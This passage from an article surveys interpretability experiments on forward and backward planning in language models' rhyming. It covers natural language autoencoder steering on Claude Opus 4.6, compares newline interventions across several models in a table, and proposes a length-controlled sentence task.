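Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report the most recent result on a large model in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one language model to describe a latent in words and another to turn the description back into a latent. They gave the carrot line to Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model than Claude 3.5 Haiku. The description of its newline latent mentioned a rabbit several times.

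The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They converted the old and new versions into latents and added the difference at the newline. When the added difference was large enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". This worked about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

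The experiment is evidence of forward planning in Opus 4.6, but weaker evidence of backward planning, because "His hunger was like a" could lead to "mouse" as easily as to "rabbit". Opus 4.6 may also have learned the line in training. Without steering, it wrote exactly the same line as Haiku, and Lindsey and colleagues had published that line in 2025. If Opus 4.6 was recalling the text, that could explain why it represented "rabbit" early. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could rule this out by repeating the experiment on new couplets.

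Comparing the newline experiments across models gives a rough idea of how much size matters:

| Model | Change made at the newline | Effect on the end of the line |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Patch in all layers (Jacopin) | New rhyme in 0.9% of lines |
| Gemma 2 9B | Steering (Maar and colleagues) | Slightly weaker than steering at the last word |
| Gemma-3-12B | Patch in all layers (Ma and Rui) | New rhyme in 0% of samples |
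| Gemma-3-27B | Patch in all layers (Ma and Rui) | New rhyme in 67% of samples |
| Qwen3-32B | Patch in all layers (Ma and Rui) | New rhyme in 1% of samples |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Patch in all layers (Ma and Rui) | New rhyme in 2% of samples |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Injected word feature (Lindsey and colleagues) | Injected word in 70% of poems |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Edited description (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues) | New word about half the time, in one couplet |

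The percentages measure different things, but the pattern still shows that size alone doesn't determine whether a model uses the newline. Gemma 2 9B uses it, while Llama-3.1-70B, with nearly eight times as many parameters, doesn't. Something else in the design or training must matter, but Ma and Rui don't establish what. A model that doesn't use the newline might still plan elsewhere, for example a few words before the rhyme.

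Within a model family, planning seems to increase with size. Larger Qwen-3 models choose "an" more reliably and respond better when researchers steer them towards a new rhyme. Forward planning appears in smaller models than backward planning, which was still weak at 14 billion parameters.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training gives models little reason to plan. When a model trains on existing text and fails to predict "an", it is still given "an" before it has to predict "accountant". A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own text has to continue from whatever it wrote, including its mistakes, which may encourage it to prepare for later words. If so, the strongest current models may plan further ahead than the open models in these studies, and the weak results for Qwen-3 would be poor evidence about them.

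A task from *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) could help measure how far ahead a model prepares. The prompt asks for a sentence of a given length that ends in a given word, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". The model in that study nearly always got the length exactly right for targets below 11 words. The model doesn't have to choose the last word itself, because the prompt names it. But the experimenter knows both the goal and its distance, and could change the latents that represent the goal at each position to find out when the other words begin to depend on it.
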